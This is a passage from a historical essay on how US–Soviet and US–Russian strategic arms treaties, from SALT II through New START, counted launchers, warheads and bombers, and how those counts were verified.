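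The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, raised the matter with President Carter at the White House on 27 September 1977. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the American record of the meeting, Gromyko calls the problem "artificially contrived". He maintained that launchers for missiles with MIRVs had distinctive features in plain view of American satellites. If he was right, the two fields contained two types of launcher, and the type rule would not have required the Soviet Union to count all of them.

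He then gave way and agreed that the Soviet Union would count every launcher in both areas toward the ceiling of 820 for land-based missiles with MIRVs. Gromyko called the decision "quite painful" and linked it to an assurance Moscow wanted. Carter had said that the United States would not seek a separate limit on how many heavy missiles could have MIRVs. The 180 launchers took up 22 per cent of the Soviet allowance.

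The concession settled the count but not the argument about types. In January 1978 Carter approved a way around it, and Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, instructed the American delegation that it could resolve the "one type/two types issue" if both sides agreed that in future they would not put missiles with and without MIRVs in launchers that looked the same. One clause of the final treaty names Derazhnya and Pervomaysk and counts all the launchers there, without saying whether they are of one type. Another requires any launcher built or substantially altered after the treaty takes effect to have external features that show which kind of missile it is for. Work already under way was exempt.

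This second clause gave each government a reason to make its weapons easier to identify. A government that built a silo or submarine for single-warhead missiles now had to make it look different, and a satellite photograph would then be enough to keep it out of the smaller category.

### Limits on warheads per missile

Rowny's comparison with rifles is fair to SALT I but a little unfair to SALT II, which had no ceiling on total warheads but did limit how many each missile could carry. Neither side could test or deploy an existing type of land-based missile with more reentry vehicles than the largest number it had tested on that type by 1 May 1979. The parties listed these numbers as ten for the SS-18, six for the SS-19, four for the SS-17 and seven for the Minuteman III.

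They also tried to close some ways around the list. A missile's final stage manoeuvres before releasing each reentry vehicle, so a government could rehearse releasing fourteen reentry vehicles while actually releasing only ten. Lowenthal noted reports that the Soviet Union had already tested the SS-18 in roughly this way. SALT II limited the number of release manoeuvres in any later test to the permitted number of reentry vehicles, whether or not the missile released anything. Another clause barred each side from using reentry vehicles lighter than the lightest it had tested on a missile carrying several, because lighter ones would have made room for more.

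The Minuteman III did not fit this system well. The United States had tested it with seven reentry vehicles but never deployed it with more than three. The general rule would have allowed 550 Minuteman IIIs to carry 3,850 warheads, although they carried 1,650. The negotiators listed the missile at seven and added a separate statement that the United States had "no plans to" test or deploy it with more than three and would not do so.

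So the treaty relied on a pledge to cover the difference of 2,200 warheads. American officials could say that further tests with seven warheads would be visible, but the missile had already flown with seven, and nobody could see inside the silos. Lowenthal doubted that either side would accept such a pledge under a treaty with deeper cuts. With smaller forces, 2,200 extra warheads would matter more, and the temptation to add them would be greater.

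Together, the limits on launchers and on warheads per missile indirectly set a high ceiling on warheads. Using only missile types it had tested by 1979, the Soviet Union could have filled its allowance of 1,200 launchers for missiles with MIRVs with 308 SS-18s carrying ten warheads each, 512 SS-19s carrying six, and 380 submarine missiles carrying seven, for a total of 8,812 warheads. The launchers it had in this category in June 1979 could have held at most about 5,900. The treaty also allowed each side one new type of light land-based missile with up to ten warheads, so the ceiling was even higher.

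### The ceilings and the 1978 data

SALT II's numerical limits were nested, with each smaller ceiling applying to part of what the larger one covered. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* gives the ceilings, and the agreed data for November 1978 give each side's numbers.

| What the ceiling covered | Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
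|---|---|---|---|
| All missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 from 1981 | 2,284 | 2,504 |
| Launchers for missiles with MIRVs, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,046 | 704 |
| Launchers for missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 | 1,046 | 704 |
| Land-based launchers for missiles with MIRVs | 820 | 550 | 576 |

The first row adds up silos, submarine tubes and bombers: 1,054, 656 and 574 for the United States, and 1,398, 950 and 156 for the Soviet Union. President Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev had agreed on the original limit of 2,400 and the limit of 1,320 at Vladivostok in 1974. Unlike the limits in SALT I, these were equal for both countries.

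The gap between 1,320 and 1,200 came from a bargain over different weapons. Carter told Gromyko he wanted to reserve 120 places for bombers with cruise missiles, to balance the Soviet advantage in very large missiles. Gromyko offered 1,250 instead of 1,200, which would have left only 70 places for these bombers, but the Soviets eventually accepted 1,200.

The top ceiling would have forced the Soviet Union to give up 254 launchers or bombers from its 1978 total, and the United States 34. The MIRV ceilings were much looser. Under the limit of 1,200, the United States could have added 154 launchers to the MIRV category and the Soviet Union 496, though no more than 244 of the Soviet additions could have been on land. By the time Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979, the Soviet Union had added 32 silos and 16 submarine tubes to the category, while its overall total was still 2,504.

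The agreements defined when a launcher began and stopped counting. A new submarine's tubes entered the total when the boat began sea trials. A silo being converted for missiles with MIRVs entered the smaller category when the work first gave a definite sign of its purpose. Launchers in reserve or under repair still counted, so a government could not lower its total by temporarily taking weapons out of service. The parties made one exception for old equipment, leaving out 177 partially dismantled American launchers for first-generation missiles.

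To remove a launcher from the count, its owner had to dismantle or destroy it under agreed procedures. According to Lowenthal, crews generally stripped out a silo's cables, cut its power connections, blew it up and filled the hole with dirt. For a submarine, they could cut out the section with the launch tubes and weld the rest of the hull together. Satellites could detect evidence of both procedures.

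Agreeing on the data was new, because in 1972 the United States had relied on its own estimate of Soviet silos. Under SALT II the two governments would have updated the figures regularly through the Standing Consultative Commission. According to the Aerospace Corporation account, the figures were meant to show that both sides were applying the categories in the same way, and the United States did not need the Soviet figures to verify compliance.

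### Reloading a silo

Counting launchers as a substitute for missiles works only if each launcher fires one missile. The Soviet SS-17 and SS-18 raised doubts about that assumption. Most missiles of the time ignited their engines inside the silo, and the exhaust damaged it. The SS-17 and SS-18 used a "cold launch", in which gas pushed the missile out before its main engine ignited, so the silo stayed largely intact. In principle, a crew could reload the silo and fire again. Lowenthal reported that American intelligence agencies still disagreed in 1982 about how quickly a crew could reload, particularly during a war.

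SALT II banned the development, testing and deployment of systems for rapidly reloading silos, but it did not ban cold launch. The parties also agreed not to store more missiles at launch sites than normal deployment required, which they defined as one missile per launcher. In the wider areas around the silos, they could keep additional missiles only for maintenance, training and replacement.

These clauses turned the assumption of one missile per launcher into an obligation, but only near the silos. Neither side had to declare how many missiles it had built, and both could keep producing them for tests and replacements. Lowenthal worried that missiles from factories close to launch sites might reach the silos without a long journey that satellites could observe. Spare missiles stored away from the silos remained uncounted, which would become a more serious problem if a later treaty required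 a government to remove missiles from their silos but let it keep the empty silos.

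## Warheads as the unit: attributed under START I, counted under New START

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, counted every deployed launcher, even an empty silo, as holding a missile, and every missile as carrying an agreed number of warheads. If a government removed a missile, or took warheads off one, its total usually stayed the same until it destroyed the launcher. The parties could therefore limit warheads, which SALT II had done only indirectly, while still mostly counting launchers.

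The American government's commentary on START I, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, describes a "warhead" as a unit of account. The physical object is the reentry vehicle. Each reentry vehicle normally counted as one warhead, but a missile could count as more warheads than it had reentry vehicles.

### The ceilings of START I

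The ceilings below come from the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*. The September 1990 totals come from the database the two governments agreed on, except for the mobile missile figure, which is the sum of two entries in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces*.

| What the ceiling covered | Ceiling | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
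| Deployed missiles with their launchers, plus heavy bombers | 1,600 | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| Of these, heavy land-based missiles | 154 | 0 | 308 |
| All attributed warheads | 6,000 | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| Of these, on land-based and submarine missiles | 4,900 | 8,210 | 9,416 |
| On mobile land-based missiles | 1,100 | 0 | 618 |
| On heavy land-based missiles | 1,540 | 0 | 3,080 |
| Throw-weight, in tonnes | 3,600 | 2,361 | 6,626 |

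The parties had seven years from the treaty's entry into force to reach these levels. The interim limits were 2,100 delivery systems and 9,150 warheads after three years, and 1,900 and 7,950 after five.

The United States wanted the smaller ceilings partly because it considered some Soviet weapons especially destabilising, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019). The two ceilings on heavy missiles, 154 missiles and 1,540 warheads, were equivalent because each SS-18 counted as ten warheads. The Soviet Union had to eliminate half of its 308 heavy-missile silos because the treaty did not let it lower the number of warheads attributed to each SS-18. Soviet officials promised in a separate letter to remove at least 22 silos a year, which comes to 154 over seven years.

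### From launchers to warheads

Article III of the treaty contains the counting rules. For a missile type already in service, each side counted the other's deployed launchers, assumed one missile in each, and multiplied by the number of warheads that the database listed for that type. The SS-18 was listed with ten, so its 308 silos counted as 3,080 warheads, and this count didn't require looking inside the silos.

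Taking a missile out of its launcher for maintenance did not change the count, and the launcher still counted as full. As long as the missile stayed at the base, it still counted as being inside the launcher, so it was not also counted as non-deployed.

Negotiators had agreed on nearly all the database numbers at a summit in Washington in December 1987. Most matched the largest number of reentry vehicles tested on that type of missile, but the Minuteman III counted as three warheads and the Poseidon as ten, although the United States had tested them with seven and fourteen. Some Soviet SS-11s carried three reentry vehicles, which could not be aimed at separate targets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* explains that the parties still counted each of these missiles as one warhead.

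Once a number was in the database, neither side could raise it or, except for the SS-11, test or deploy a missile with more reentry vehicles than the number listed. The United States had separately pledged under SALT II to keep the Minuteman III at three warheads, and START I made this an ordinary treaty obligation.

Inspectors could examine a deployed missile only to confirm that it carried no more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to it. A missile that counted as eight warheads could carry four and still comply with the treaty. The inspections were meant to ensure that the attributed total remained an upper limit on the real one.

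### New missiles and the 40 per cent rule

The database could not cover missiles that did not yet exist, so the negotiators agreed to count a new type as carrying at least the largest number of reentry vehicles on any of its test flights. START I also counted simulated releases, which SALT II had limited. If a missile released four reentry vehicles and went through the motions of releasing two more, the test counted as six. Decoy releases did not count, provided that they were visibly different from reentry vehicle releases.

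This made it more important for each side to see the other's tests clearly. Under SALT II, each government decided for itself what it could encrypt. START I required the testing side to broadcast its telemetry unencrypted and hand over recordings, with exceptions for up to eleven tests a year.

But a government could still test a missile with fewer reentry vehicles than it was able to carry. The 40 per cent rule addressed this by setting a minimum based on throw-weight:

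minimum number of warheads = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on the type, rounded down.

Suppose a new missile has a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it weighs 150 kilograms. Forty per cent of the throw-weight is 800 kilograms, and 800 ÷ 150 is 5.3, so the missile counts as at least five warheads. It counts as five even if its owner has tested it with only two, and as eight if its owner has tested it with eight.

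Without the rule, the owner could have tested this missile with two reentry vehicles, deployed 100 missiles that counted as 200 warheads, and then loaded three more warheads on each in a crisis. Under the rule, the 100 missiles would have counted as 500 warheads from the start.

The 40 per cent figure was a compromise. By the American commentary's estimate, modern missiles use about half of their throw-weight for reentry vehicles and the rest for fuel, guidance and the release mechanism. Soviet negotiators worried that some of their less efficient designs would count as more warheads than they could carry, so they insisted on 40 per cent. At 50 per cent, the missile in the example would have counted as at least six warheads.

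The result resembles Glenn Kent's index of weapon stations, which also took the larger of two numbers, one from flight tests and one from throw-weight. START I used the idea only for new missiles and only to set a minimum. It also left a gap for new missiles that carried their reentry vehicles in a front section of a "fundamentally new design". For these, the number from flight tests applied alone until a joint commission decided whether to use the 40 per cent rule. Each side could have at most two such missile types.

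### Downloading

Attributing a fixed number of warheads to each missile type was awkward for a government that wanted to keep its missiles but put fewer warheads on them. START I let each side lower the attributed number for some existing types, which was called downloading, but capped the total reduction at 1,250 warheads at any one time.

The cap existed because downloading is easy to reverse. If a missile has places for seven reentry vehicles and carries three, a crew can put four back. A country with many partly empty missiles could therefore quickly exceed the ceiling of 6,000.

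Reducing the warheads on a single type of missile could use up most of a country's allowance. In 1987 the two governments had counted the Soviet SS-N-18, a submarine missile, as carrying seven warheads. In late 1990 Soviet officials told Washington that they had reduced every SS-N-18 to three. The database therefore listed three per missile, but the other four still counted against the Soviet allowance. The 672 warheads attributed to the force in September 1990 imply 224 missiles, so the reduction used 896 (224 × 4) of the 1,250 allowed and left 354. Reducing all 500 American Minuteman IIIs from three warheads to one would have used 1,000.

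Several further rules made downloading harder to reverse or easier to monitor:

- Apart from the Minuteman III and the SS-N-18, each side could download only two types, by no more than four warheads per missile and 500 in total.
- Land-based missiles of one type could not have different attributed numbers at the same base, and submarine missiles of one type could not have different numbers at bases on the same ocean. An inspector at a given base therefore had only one number to check for each type.
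- A side that downloaded any Minuteman III, or took more than two warheads off another type, had to destroy the missile's reentry vehicle platform and install a new one.

The platform is, roughly, the structure that holds the reentry vehicles. If a platform with seven places is replaced by one with three, a crew needs new hardware as well as spare warheads to restore the old load. This safeguard was weaker than it looks, because the treaty did not define the platform, each side decided what to destroy, and nobody had the right to verify the destruction.

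### When a weapon started and stopped counting

A missile came under START I's rules when it first left the factory. A silo began to count when builders had finished the excavation and the concrete, or twelve months after they broke ground, whichever came first. A submarine's tubes began to count when the boat first entered the water, whereas under SALT II they had not counted until sea trials. Once a silo or tube began to count under START I, it counted as holding a missile.

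A silo could therefore count before its intended missile had flown. Such a missile had no attributed warhead number, because that number depended on flight tests. Under the American commentary's solution, the owner would declare that the silo held an existing type and convert it on paper later.

Removing a launcher from the count was much harder. To remove a silo, a country had to excavate it to a depth of at least eight metres or destroy it with explosives to a depth of at least six. To remove submarine tubes, it had to cut the missile section out of the boat. Until then, the treaty still attributed warheads to the launcher, even if everyone knew it carried none.

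Ukraine was an extreme case. It inherited Soviet missiles and bombers when the Soviet Union broke up, and later sent all the nuclear warheads to Russia. The January 1998 data still listed 932 warheads for Ukraine, because it had not yet destroyed the missiles and aircraft to which the treaty attributed them.

The American count had similar oddities, and the U.S. State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010) lists several. The Air Force emptied its 50 Peacekeeper silos by 2005 but did not destroy them, so they remained "deployed". In 1998, when the silos still held missiles, they accounted for 500 warheads. After the Navy converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles, their 96 tubes could no longer hold ballistic missiles but still counted as 96 Trident missiles with eight warheads each, or 768 warheads. In one storage area, some submarine missiles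 counted as deployed while others next to them did not, because the number of "deployed" missiles had to match the number of tubes.

Overcounting was partly intentional. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The New START Treaty* (2010) points out that an attributed total reflects "upload potential", the extra warheads a country could add fairly quickly to missiles and launchers it already has. This is a reasonable argument for counting the Peacekeeper silos, which the Air Force could in principle have refilled, but not for counting the 96 tubes, which could not have held a ballistic missile.

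### The Moscow Treaty

By 2002 Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin wanted fewer strategic warheads without another long negotiation over rules. Their Moscow Treaty limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads by the end of 2012 but did not define which warheads counted.

Each government could therefore use its own definition. The United States counted the warheads on its deployed missiles and the bomber weapons stored near the aircraft, but left out submarines in overhaul. Russia rejected this definition and did not count bomber weapons, because none were on the bombers.

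The Moscow Treaty did not require either side to report a total until 31 December 2012, and New START replaced it in February 2011, so neither side ever had to. Until START I expired in December 2009, its inspections and data exchanges still gave each government good information about the other's launchers.

The Union of Concerned Scientists compared the totals that the different rules gave for the two arsenals in about 2009. The START I figures are official and the others are estimates.

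| Counting rules | American warheads | Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 5,916 | 3,897 |
| The American definition under the Moscow Treaty | 2,202 | 2,504 |
| New START | 1,762 | 1,741 |

The United States had 52 per cent more warheads than Russia under START I's rules, 12 per cent fewer under its own definition for the Moscow Treaty, and almost the same number under New START's rules. The American total was so much lower under the later rules because many American missiles carried far fewer warheads than START I attributed to them. The Trident II, for example, counted as eight but carried about four on average. The United States had removed more warheads than START I's downloading rules let it deduct.

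### New START counts the actual load

New START changed how warheads on missiles are counted. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* defines the number of warheads as the number of reentry vehicles actually on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber. Two identical missiles in neighbouring silos could therefore count differently, one as a single warhead and the other as three. The treaty text is available from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works on nuclear security.

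The rule covered conventional reentry vehicles as well as nuclear ones, so inspectors could count a reentry vehicle without knowing what was inside it.

New START also changed the meaning of "deployed". START I counted nearly every launcher as deployed until its owner destroyed it, whereas New START counted a launcher as deployed only if it held a missile. Some launchers used for testing, training or space launches never counted as deployed, even when they held one. The ceilings of 700 missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads applied only to deployed weapons. A separate ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers included empty launchers and bombers out of service.

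For example, when a submarine enters a long overhaul, its crew unloads the missiles. The missiles no longer count toward the limit of 700, and their warheads no longer count toward the limit of 1,550, but the empty tubes still count toward the limit of 800. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the negotiators added this third limit during the talks.

New START dropped START I's separate ceilings on heavy missiles, mobile missiles and throw-weight. It also allowed cheaper ways to remove a launcher from the count. A country could fill a silo with gravel instead of blowing it up, or disable a submarine's tubes by removing the hatches and, where fitted, the gas generators that eject the missiles. The United States could finally remove the Peacekeeper silos and the 96 converted tubes from its total.

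The easier conversion procedures caused a dispute. Each side could devise its own method and might have to demonstrate it, but the other side had no right to reject it. In 2019 Russia's ambassador to Washington said that Moscow would not discuss extending New START until the United States dealt with Russian concerns about American conversions.

New START counted warheads more accurately than START I, but its count did not reflect how many warheads a missile could carry, as START I's had. The United States planned to keep 240 deployed Trident missiles under New START. At four warheads each, they would carry 960. At the eight that START I had attributed to them, they would carry 1,920, which alone exceeds the ceiling of 1,550. New START limited the number of empty launchers but not the number of empty places on a missile, so it gave less protection against breakout by reloading. Russia had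 fewer missiles and bombers, so it had less room to add warheads in this way.

### Checking a number without seeing the design

Inspectors checking an attributed number needed to know only the missile's type and that it carried no more warheads than its limit. Under New START, they needed the declared load of each individual missile, which the parties compiled from three kinds of information.

The first was a permanent identifier, usually a serial number, which NTI's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* required the owner to put on every missile and bomber. The owner also had to display a deployed missile's identifier on or near its launcher. START I had required identifiers only for mobile land-based missiles.

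The parties also kept a shared database, which they updated by notifying each other whenever a missile went into or came out of a launcher and whenever weapons moved between declared sites. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory. A single missile found where the database did not list it would therefore have been enough to show a violation, so inspectors did not have to count a whole arsenal.

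The rest came from short-notice inspections. Of the 18 allowed each year, up to ten could take place at bases with deployed weapons. An inspection of a missile's warheads went as follows:

1. The team landed in the country and then named the base it wanted to visit.
2. At the base, the hosts told the team how many reentry vehicles were on each missile there.
3. The team chose one missile.
4. The hosts gave access to the front of that missile, with covers over the reentry vehicles to hide their design. The covers had to leave the number of objects evident.
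5. The inspectors read the missile's identifier, counted the covered objects and compared the total with the number the hosts had given.

The hosts had to declare the number of warheads on every missile before they knew which one the team would choose. If they had put extra warheads on several missiles, they could not correct the list afterwards. The numbers also had to match exactly, so a missile with too few reentry vehicles was as much of a discrepancy as one with too many.

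Inspectors still checked only a sample of missiles. If, hypothetically, one missile in ten carries an undeclared warhead and the team picks at random, a single inspection has a 10 per cent chance of finding one, and ten inspections in a year have a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If only one missile in a hundred carries an extra warhead, the chance over ten inspections falls to about 10 per cent. The system was therefore much better at deterring a large violation than a small one. This was probably acceptable, since a handful of extra warheads would hardly have altered the balance between two forces of this size.

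Inspectors never counted all the warheads in the declared total of 1,550. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* nonetheless regards the treaty as the first to verify actual warhead numbers. Critics thought it gave up too much verification elsewhere. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, from a conservative think tank in Washington, objected that only two of START I's verification provisions had survived relatively intact. Among other things, the United States lost its permanent monitoring post outside a Russian missile factory. The Congressional Research Service gives a partial answer to this objection, noting that by 2010 American officials had learned a great deal about the Russian force from fifteen years of START I, and that Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s.

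Under New START, the public learned less than the inspectors did. START I had produced detailed published tables, but the first New START release contained "just six numbers", as Kristensen complained in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*.

### The last totals

The first row of the table below shows those six numbers as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* reports them. The other rows show the last totals each government published.

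| Date | American warheads | American deployed missiles and bombers | American launchers and bombers | Russian warheads | Russian deployed missiles and bombers | Russian launchers and bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 1,800 | 882 | 1,124 | 1,537 | 521 | 865 |
| September 2022 | 1,420 | 659 | 800 | 1,549 | 540 | 759 |
| March 2023 | 1,419 | 662 | 800 | Not provided | Not provided | Not provided |

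The first row gives some idea of how much the exchange improved on outside estimates. Ten months earlier, the Union of Concerned Scientists had estimated 1,762 American warheads under these rules, within 40 of the declared number. Its estimate for Russia was 1,741, about 200 too high. Part of the difference may reflect changes in the Russian force during those months, but outside analysts had more trouble estimating Russian missile loads than American ones.

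By September 2022, when Russia declared a total one warhead below the ceiling, no American inspector had visited a Russian base for more than two years. In January 2023, the United States formally found Russia in violation for refusing inspections. The Arms Control Association quotes an American report that the government was "unable to make a determination" that Russia had complied with the warhead limit throughout 2022, although it judged that Russia was probably under the limit at the end of the year.

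Notifications and data exchanges soon stopped too. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 and had stopped sending notifications by March, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. When Russia did not deliver its data in March, the United States withheld its own full update, but in May it voluntarily published its three totals for 1 March, as TASS's *US had 1,419 deployed nuclear warheads in March* (2023) reported. Russia published nothing comparable before the treaty expired in 2026.

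American satellites could still photograph Russian silos and submarines. Under START I's rules, analysts could have multiplied the number of launchers by the warheads attributed to each missile type to get a total. That total would have been far above the real load, and without inspections they could not have confirmed that it was still an upper limit. New START had no attributed numbers for missiles, so analysts could not calculate a total this way. One extra warhead on each of 100 Russian missiles would have raised the total from 1,549 to 1,649 without changing how the silos looked from above.

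## Bombers: a number set by agreement instead of by load

A B-52 can carry twenty nuclear cruise missiles, a load of ordinary bombs or nothing, and it normally sits on the airfield with no nuclear weapons aboard. A cruise missile flies on wings like a small pilotless aircraft, so a bomber can release it far from the target. Satellite images show how many bombers there are, but nobody can tell how many warheads to count for an empty bomber by looking at it. Negotiators therefore had to agree on a number, and the numbers they chose varied widely.

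| Agreement | How a B-52 equipped for 20 cruise missiles counted |
|---|---|
| SALT I | Not at all |
| SALT II | As one unit, the same as a launcher for a missile with MIRVs |
| START I | As one bomber and 10 warheads, or 20 warheads if the country already had 150 such bombers |
| START II (never in force) | As 20 warheads |
| Moscow Treaty | However its owner chose |
| New START | As one bomber and one warhead |

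### Which aircraft counted

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II, 1979) defines heavy bombers as the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. It also includes future types that could do the same job at least as well, and any type equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres or for air-launched ballistic missiles.

Every aircraft of a listed type normally counted toward the ceiling. This would have included 31 Myasishchev aircraft that the Soviet Union used as tankers, to refuel other aircraft in flight. The treaty therefore exempted any aircraft with "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features which show that it cannot do a heavy bomber's job. A tanker that visibly lacked a bomb bay would qualify. A new coat of paint would not, because a repainted bomber can still drop bombs, and neither would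 removing the bombsight, because the change would not be visible to satellites.

The 31 tankers did not yet have such features, so the Soviet Union promised to add them within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The features would have let the United States classify the aircraft correctly from satellite images. The treaty never entered into force, so the deadline never took effect.

The test was weaker for aircraft that counted as heavy bombers either way. The United States could keep a B-52 without cruise missiles out of the smaller category for cruise-missile carriers as long as it differed externally from those carriers, even if the difference did not affect what the aircraft could do.

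The negotiators exempted other aircraft by name. SALT II declared that the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine relative of the Tupolev-95, was a different type in its existing configuration. Under START I, the Soviet Union kept 37 Bear D naval aircraft out of the count by exhibiting them to the Americans and accepting restrictions on where it based them.

Later treaties also exempted some bombers that carried only conventional weapons. START I allowed each side up to 75 conventional, training and converted bombers outside the main ceilings. New START did not limit conventional bombers if the other side could tell them from nuclear ones of the same type. By then inspectors could examine the aircraft up close, so the differences no longer had to be visible from space.

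### The Backfire

The Soviet Tu-22M, which NATO called the Backfire, was a swing-wing bomber that entered service in 1974. The United States could use satellites to count Backfires at their factory and bases, but not to settle whether the aircraft was a heavy bomber. According to the Aerospace Corporation, the Backfire and cruise missiles were the two major issues that blocked SALT II after the Vladivostok meeting of 1974. In March 1977 the United States proposed deeper cuts or, as an alternative, leaving both issues for a later treaty. The Soviet Union rejected both proposals. Its forces were already above the planned ceiling, so for each Backfire that counted, it would have had to give up a silo, a submarine tube or another bomber.

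American agencies disagreed about how far the Backfire could fly. The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy* describes how analysts could measure the fuselage in satellite photographs, estimate how much fuel would fit inside, and make assumptions about the engines and the flight path. In 1976 the CIA and the State Department put the range at about 6,500 to 7,700 kilometres, and the Air Force put it at 10,000. START I later used 8,000 kilometres as a threshold in a rule about other aircraft, and the 1976 estimates fall on opposite sides of it.

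The early Backfires also had probes for refuelling in flight, which would have brought many American targets within reach. But the Soviet Union had few tankers and showed no sign of building more. The bomber's real range proved to be near the bottom of the CIA's estimate.

Soviet officials gave even lower figures for the Backfire, 2,200 to 2,400 kilometres. In *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President's Assistant*, Kissinger reported telling them that this was close to the range of ship-launched cruise missiles that Washington was willing to include in the talks. He implied that if those missiles were strategic at that distance, the Backfire was too.

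The two governments never agreed on how to classify the Backfire bomber, but the Soviet Union promised to limit its range and production. In an American record of September 1977 from the Office of the Historian, Gromyko says the aircraft has a radius of action of 2,200 kilometres. He also says the Soviet Union will not give it intercontinental range, by refuelling or otherwise, or increase its production rate. At Vienna in 1979, Brezhnev confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering SALT II on the basis of these commitments.

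START I repeated the arrangement. *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, an American government commentary, explains that the United States again wanted to count the Backfire but gave way. In return, the Soviet Union declared that it would have no more than 300 Backfires in its air force and 200 in its navy. The declaration was politically but not legally binding. It also required little of the Soviet Union, which had built just under 500 by the time production ended in the early 1990s.

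### Ten warheads for twenty missiles

SALT II limited air-launched cruise missiles only loosely. Gromyko had proposed counting each bomber that carried them as one missile with MIRVs, and the ceiling of 1,320 used that rule. A B-52 with 20 cruise missiles therefore counted the same as a Minuteman III with three warheads.

Another clause limited the missiles to an average of 28 for each bomber equipped to carry them. Each bomber counted as carrying the most missiles that any bomber of its type was equipped to carry. Bombers of existing types could carry no more than 20 each, so the average mattered only for larger aircraft that either side might build later. A country with 100 B-52s at 20 missiles each could have added 100 new aircraft with 36 each and still averaged 28.

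START I assigned each bomber an agreed number of warheads. Under the treaty text from the U.S. State Department, a bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads if it was American and eight if it was Soviet, up to a set number of aircraft. The Soviet figure was lower because Soviet bombers carried fewer missiles.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads attributed to each bomber | 10 | 8 |
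| Number of bombers that could count at this rate | 150 | 180 |
| Total attributed | 1,500 | 1,440 |
| Most cruise missiles allowed on each bomber | 20 | 16 |
| Most that these bombers could carry | 3,000 | 2,880 |
| Cruise missiles left out of the count | 1,500 | 1,440 |

Soviet negotiators worried that the rule left out too many American missiles. As a compromise, any bomber above the set number counted as carrying the largest load that any aircraft of its type and variant was equipped for. According to the American commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, a B-52G above that number would count as 12 warheads and a B-52H as 20, even though some B-52Hs were equipped for only 12.

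A nuclear bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it carried. The same kind of aircraft could count as ten or as one, depending on whether it was equipped for those missiles, so a government had an obvious reason to claim the lower count. To make this harder, START I required visible differences between the two versions and separate air bases for them. Each side also had to store its long-range nuclear cruise missiles at least 100 kilometres from the bases of nuclear bombers that counted as one.

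The number START I attributed to a bomber was usually too low, unlike the number for a missile, so a country could have more than 6,000 weapons and still comply. Suppose the United States had used all 4,900 warheads that the treaty allowed on missiles. It could have used the remaining 1,100 for 110 bombers, each counted as ten warheads. If each bomber had carried 20 cruise missiles, the real total would have been 7,100.

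American negotiators had pushed for this discount. Pifer (2010), in *New START: Good News for Arms Control*, explains that they did so because bombers are slower than missiles, can be recalled, and have to get past air defences that no treaty limited. A ballistic missile reaches another continent in about half an hour and nobody can call it back, so a government that fears a surprise attack has more to fear from 1,000 warheads on missiles than from 1,000 on bombers.

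The argument also suited the United States, which had more bomber weapons. In September 1990, bombers accounted for 2,353 of the 10,563 warheads that START I attributed to the United States and 855 of the 10,271 it attributed to the Soviet Union.

START II would have ended the discount. *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the two governments agreed to stop the "deliberate undercounting" and count the actual weapons. Under the Moscow Treaty, the American count included weapons stored at bomber bases. Kristensen notes that the United States then moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from those bases to central storage, where they did not count.

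### One bomber, one warhead

New START counted the warheads actually loaded on each deployed missile, but it counted every deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that counting real loads would have given zero for every bomber, even though both sides stored nuclear weapons on or near the bases and could load them. It presents the count of one as a balance between these two facts, and justifies such a low number by saying that bombers are not first-strike weapons.

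In March 2010 Kristensen estimated how many deployed strategic warheads the rule would leave uncounted. The United States had about 2,100 but would be counted as having 1,650, a difference of roughly 450. Russia had about 2,600 but would be counted as having 1,740, a difference of roughly 860. At the Russian base at Engels, 36 bombers would count as 36 warheads even if the bunkers held hundreds.

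Whether counting one weapon per bomber is an undercount depends on what "deployed" means. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) points out that one per bomber is too many if only weapons on board are deployed, but far too few if weapons in a bunker beside the runway are deployed too. The second meaning seems more useful for judging what a country could do with a few days' warning, and Kristensen's figures are the better guide for that purpose.

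American officials said they had wanted to count the actual number of weapons on bombers, but Russia refused to let inspectors into the storage bunkers. That explains why the negotiators needed a fixed number, but not why they set it at one weapon per bomber. A higher number would not have required bunker inspections either, and Kristensen asked why they had not chosen 10, as in START I, or 12, which he considered a middling load.

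Russia may have had other reasons. It had not counted stored bomber weapons under the Moscow Treaty and may have wanted to continue that practice.

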